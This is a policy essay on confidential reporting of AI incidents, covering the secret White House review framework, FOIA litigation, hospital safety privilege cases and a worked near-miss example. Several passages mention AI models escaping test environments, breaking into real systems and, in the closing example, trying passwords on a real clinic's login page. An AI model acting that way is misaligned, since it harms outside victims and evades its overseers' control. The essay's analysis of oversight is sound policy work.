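Confidential reporting could make developers more candid and still leave everyone else worse off. Outsiders bear part of the risk when a model escapes a test environment or helps an attacker, but they can't read the reports or see whether anyone acted on them.

An arrangement has legitimacy if the people it affects have good reason to accept it. Accountability means that somebody can demand an explanation from a company or an official, and impose a consequence if the explanation is poor. Mark Bovens, a Dutch political scientist, defined it in much this way in 2007, as a relationship between an actor and a forum that asks questions and passes judgement. The forum can be a court, an auditor or a committee of Congress rather than the public, so a confidential report can still have consequences. But confidentiality limits who can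 question the company, and any immunity granted also limits the consequences it can face for a poor explanation.

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that a democracy can legitimately keep secrets as long as it decides openly which ones to keep and why. NASA's scheme for pilots meets that standard, because anyone can read its rules and object to them. If a scheme's rules are also secret, outsiders can judge it only by the reputation of the people in charge.

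### Late warnings

Secrecy is most dangerous for organisations whose systems a model has already entered. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach at least 29 days after OpenAI's security team recorded it, and the flaw stayed open in the meantime.

A law can deal with much of this by separating the warning to victims from the analysis of the failure. The developer would have to tell the victim promptly what the model did, when, and which files or accounts it touched, but could keep its account of why its controls failed private. The draft SAFE scheme takes roughly this approach and sets the deadline for notifying victims before all others.

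Warning the people at risk works well after a break-in with one known victim, but badly when the developer can't tell who is at risk. This may happen if a model uploads malicious software to a public software library and strangers download it. A dangerous capability puts almost everybody at risk, so warning them all would mean making the information public.

Victims who are warned about a failure can also make it public. In the earlier worked example, a developer that reported a failure through a confidential channel had a 10% chance of publicity and came out ahead by 1. If a duty to warn the victim raised that chance to 50%, reporting would leave the developer worse off by 3. The duty should therefore apply whether or not the developer files a confidential report, so that it can't avoid the added risk of publicity by not telling the regulator.

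### Rules that only insiders have read

Officials who hold companies' secrets are hard to judge, and may grow close to the companies. For example, an executive order in June 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House wouldn't say what was in it or who had seen it.

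Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies reviewed the framework in Washington the next day, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three sources told Axios that officials had no plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune and Semafor reported the same from their own sources, so the secrecy is not in doubt.

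Descriptions of the framework's contents come from leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. Various officials, rather than one office, conduct the review. If a dangerous model passed the review, a member of Congress would struggle to show that officials had broken their own rules, or even to work out whom to summon.

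The companies had also seen a draft and sent back edits. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so they too have been relying on memory. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while officials largely left out open-source developers. Leaving them out is less unfair than it sounds, because the framework reportedly excludes open models. Regulators also routinely consult the companies they regulate, but outsiders can normally compare the draft with the final rule and see whose suggestions were adopted.

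None of this proves that officials went easy on anyone. In June, according to Forlini, the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The government can therefore act forcefully against a developer, but officials also need developers' cooperation for voluntary reviews. Outsiders can't tell whether officials put enforcement or cooperation first when a review turns up something alarming.

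The executive order classifies the process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Publishing it might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but not the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review covers them. It also describes a bill that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Congress could then ask questions on the public's behalf. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

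### The lawsuit over the framework

More than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

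On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the government withheld:

- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July.
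- A seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority.
- 28 emails and letters telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The decision to withhold the 28 messages is the easiest to defend. According to the government, the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes, and developers might stop supplying such lists if journalists could read them.

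In the case of the framework, the government warned of "grave damage to national security" from releasing information that it had shown to several companies' staff in August. That warning is hard to understand unless all of those staff had security clearances. The government also relied on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. If judges accept that argument, a promise of confidentiality meant to make companies more forthcoming will also help officials hide the rules they apply to those companies. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the argument.

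Secret rules may not make developers more candid. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing would know too little about the review to volunteer for it.

The administration handled its September accord with six developers differently, publishing the text on the day they signed it. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) explain in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that a committee of each company's own board will evaluate its external auditor's reports. Directors can demand answers and dismiss a chief executive, so this provides some accountability, but not to the people a runaway model might harm.

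### Immunity and the victim's evidence

Companies that expect no punishment have less reason to be careful, and denying victims evidence can weaken deterrence almost as much as denying them the right to sue. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million to prevent a 10% chance of an accident that would do $30 million of damage to others. If victims can always recover their losses, skipping the precaution costs the developer $3 million on average, so it pays for the precaution. If secrecy halves the victims' chance of proving their case, that average cost falls to $1.5 million, and the developer saves money by taking the risk.

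American hospitals have spent years in court over the federal privilege for their safety reports. Luvetta Goff died after back surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and her estate asked for a report that a surgical nurse had filed that day through the hospital's safety system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that the privilege didn't protect the kind of information that state rules required in an incident report.

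The same court refined this in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016). A hospital that files the reports the state requires can keep the rest of its safety file private. If it hasn't filed them, a judge can go through the file and extract what the hospital should have reported.

The privilege can obstruct regulators too. Illinois officials investigating some pharmacists at Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, demanded the company's reports of medication errors. A state appeals court held in 2012 that the federal privilege let the company refuse.

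Hospitals can fairly argue that many of the reports withheld from patients would not exist without the privilege, though nobody knows how many. Patients can also still sue using their medical records. The Kentucky compromise seems sensible because it lets a hospital keep its analysis private in exchange for disclosing the facts.

If the hospital privilege were extended to AI developers, victims of AI failures would be in a weaker position than patients. An organisation attacked by an AI agent may have only its own server logs, while the developer holds the transcript showing what the agent was told and what it did. A legislature that copied the privilege would need to exclude transcripts and logs from it and require developers to preserve them. It could also limit any leniency to regulators' penalties, as the White House task force's November advice did.

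### Who decides what counts as an incident

If the members of a reporting scheme write its definitions, they can report honestly and still omit most of what worries the public. For instance, a scheme that defined incidents as Google did would not have received a report of Gemini's three break-ins.

Accascina, the former UN official who once reported his own flying mistake to NASA, makes a broader version of this criticism in CircleID. SAFE's draft gives no role to any international public institution, and the people most exposed to harm may live in countries with no large AI developer and no representation in the scheme. Accascina also expects the categories to become fixed during the pilot phase and to be hard for newcomers to change afterward.

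Accascina's precedent is ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. It grew out of a 1998 US government paper, to which he contributed, and the US government kept its special oversight role until 2016. He thinks the mistake was to assume that international legitimacy could come later. The internet worked rather well during those years, but that is less reassuring for a private scheme covering AI failures. Countries could see whether web addresses worked, whereas they can't see which failures such a scheme has left out.

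Companies can reasonably reply that they understand the technology and move faster than the UN. Accascina accepts this. He wants public institutions to help write the definitions and distribute the lessons, but doesn't ask for them to have a veto or access to confidential reports. He suggests the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Their involvement would probably reduce candour very little, because no outsider would learn which company had reported what.

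Governments can get definitions wrong too. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises New York's RAISE Act for identifying the models it covers by the resources needed to train them. A model that took fewer resources to train can still be dangerous if somebody gives it tools and lets it act alone. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never see what it does, so Matias and Zhang also want reports from the businesses that deploy models. They warn that the Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

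### Briefings that replace disclosure

A developer that has privately told officials about a failure may feel that it has done its duty. The White House framework could encourage this. Axios's sources said in September that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, so a developer could follow it fully without telling the public about a failure.

Private briefings also give companies a good opportunity to lobby officials. An executive can describe a model's dangerous new hacking ability, then argue that only trusted companies should have such models. The argument may be right, but no rival or critic is there to answer it, and the officials may have no independent evidence to check it against.

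Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that developers often run models internally without the usual safeguards, so published tests may not show how the models behave in internal use. Chan is not hostile to AI developers; that month he published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

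Confidential briefings to governments are still useful because officials sometimes need to hear about a danger before anyone fully understands it or, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, before attackers can learn the details. A public register could list each briefing's date, the company, and the subject in a few words. The content would stay secret, but a congressional committee would know what to ask about.

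### Whether openness wins acceptance

Governments often open up their procedures because they believe people will then think better of the result, as de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) note in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*. Experiments only partly support this belief.

De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) gave people descriptions of how representatives in schools had made decisions, and varied how much the descriptions revealed. People accepted the process more readily when they learned the reasons for the decision, even if they got only a careful explanation after a closed meeting. Full openness did better than this only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally. The later journal version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, calls the idea of a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy naive.

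The benefit of transparency also depends on the subject of the decision. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (De Fine Licht, 2014) builds on earlier findings that transparency can reduce perceived legitimacy. According to Business of Government (2014), its experiment had more than 1,000 participants and found transparency less effective for decisions that involve trade-offs about human life or well-being. Decisions about dangerous AI models often involve such trade-offs. Research on lobbying found that more transparency did not, on average, change people's trust in interest groups or how corrupt they thought the groups were.

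Complete secrecy seems to reduce public support. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a randomised survey experiment in Germany, found that people supported an international agreement less if they learned that governments had negotiated it in secret. This held for environmental agreements as well as trade deals.

These results are compatible, since people may dislike an entirely hidden process yet be satisfied with a decent explanation afterwards. If so, a confidential channel could recover much of its lost support by publishing its reasons and lessons while keeping its files private.

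However, the experiments measured whether people accepted a process, not whether they had good reason to. A company with good public relations could win acceptance for a bad decision. The experiments also dealt with schools and treaties, where participants had little reason to suspect that someone was hiding an accident. Even if openness never made anyone happier, someone would still need access to the evidence to check whether the explanation was true.

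### Comparing the safeguards

Each safeguard below restores something that secrecy or immunity removes. The estimates of how much each might reduce candour are judgements based on evidence from aviation, central banking and other fields, because nobody has measured these effects for AI.

| Safeguard | What it restores | What it may cost in candour |
|---|---|---|
| De-identified public lessons | Outsiders can fix the same fault and see that the channel is useful | Little for common faults, more if only one developer could have had the failure |
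| Secrecy with an end date | Outsiders can eventually judge the company and the regulator | A moderate amount: Fed members became guarded despite a five-year delay |
| Independent custodian | Neither the companies nor the prosecutors control the reports | Probably nothing, and reports may increase |
| No protection for recklessness or concealment | Authorities can punish the worst conduct | Little if the exclusions are clear, more if companies can't predict them |
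| Published counts | Outsiders can see whether anyone uses the channel | Little for industry totals, more for figures on each company |
| Audits of unreported events | Somebody can discover silence and penalise it | Probably nothing, although some companies may investigate less |

Public lessons are the most useful, provided people can find them. Flores, the reader who replied to Accascina, recalls that a cloud firewall detected an escape by ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team first took it for an ordinary security incident, then described it as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, which the press overlooked for months. A short bulletin would have reached more engineers.

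When removing a name wouldn't hide the source, a custodian could wait until it has several similar reports and publish one lesson from all of them. But waiting is dangerous if the fault is still active elsewhere, so the custodian should then privately alert the other developers at once.

Accascina's rule for the bulletins is "reports confidential, lessons public", with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out real dangers, but it wouldn't make the final decision about what is safe to publish, because someone who wants to keep an embarrassing fact quiet can present almost any such fact as a security risk.

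The end date for confidentiality needs to be chosen carefully, because secrecy that outlasts the deadline for victims to sue protects the company at their expense. Promptly telling victims the facts mostly solves this problem.

Published counts mean little without audits of randomly chosen test runs. But the auditor shouldn't read the custodian's files, or companies will treat a report to the custodian as an admission to the auditor. Instead, the custodian could give the company a receipt for each report, like NASA's dated strip, and the auditor could check that every failure in the sample has a receipt.

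Excluding concealment from protection discourages almost no honest reporting, because a company that reports honestly never needs protection for hiding something. An exclusion for recklessness is harder to get right, because an engineer may not know in advance whether a regulator will call a shortcut reckless. Examples of conduct that does and does not count as reckless would help.

### One near miss, from report to lesson

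Suppose a developer hires a contractor to test whether its model can break into the booking system of a fictional clinic. The contractor forgets to block the model's internet access. The model searches for the clinic's name, finds a real clinic with the same name, and tries four passwords on its login page. All four fail, and the model returns to the fictional target.

A week later, an engineer at the developer notices this in a transcript. She tells her manager and reports it to the custodian, which sends back a dated receipt. The company preserves the transcript and the network logs, which no privilege covers. The next day it tells the real clinic when the attempts took place, where they came from and that they failed. It doesn't explain why the test was online. The clinic may call a newspaper, but the company would have had to warn the clinic in any case.

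The custodian phones the engineer and learns that the contractor built the test from a template it also uses for three other developers. The custodian alerts all three without saying whose model was involved. Each can still narrow the source down to the contractor's three other clients, so the source has some anonymity, but not much.

A month later the company sends its full analysis and asks the custodian to leave the text of the template out of the bulletin, since it could show an attacker how to exploit similar tests. The custodian agrees to withhold it for 90 days while the contractor's customers repair their copies. The company also asks the custodian to omit that staff skipped a safety check to meet a launch date. The custodian removes the date, which would identify the company, but reports the skipped check, because the only harm from publishing it is embarrassment.

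The first bulletin advises developers to block internet access with a setting outside the test software, where the model can't change it, and to make sure fictional targets don't share names with real organisations. The custodian adds the case to its published total. The regulator can't use the report to fine the company.

Six months later, an auditor picks 200 of the company's test runs at random. In one of them, from before the clinic case, the same model had tried to log in to a real shop's website, and staff had closed the alert without reporting it, so there is no receipt. The company keeps its protection for the clinic case, but the regulator can demand an explanation for the login attempt and punish the company for concealing it.

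A different contractor built the earlier test, so the faulty template can't have been the whole problem. The custodian revises its bulletin and tells developers to search their old transcripts for any attempt to log in to a real website, whoever built the test.
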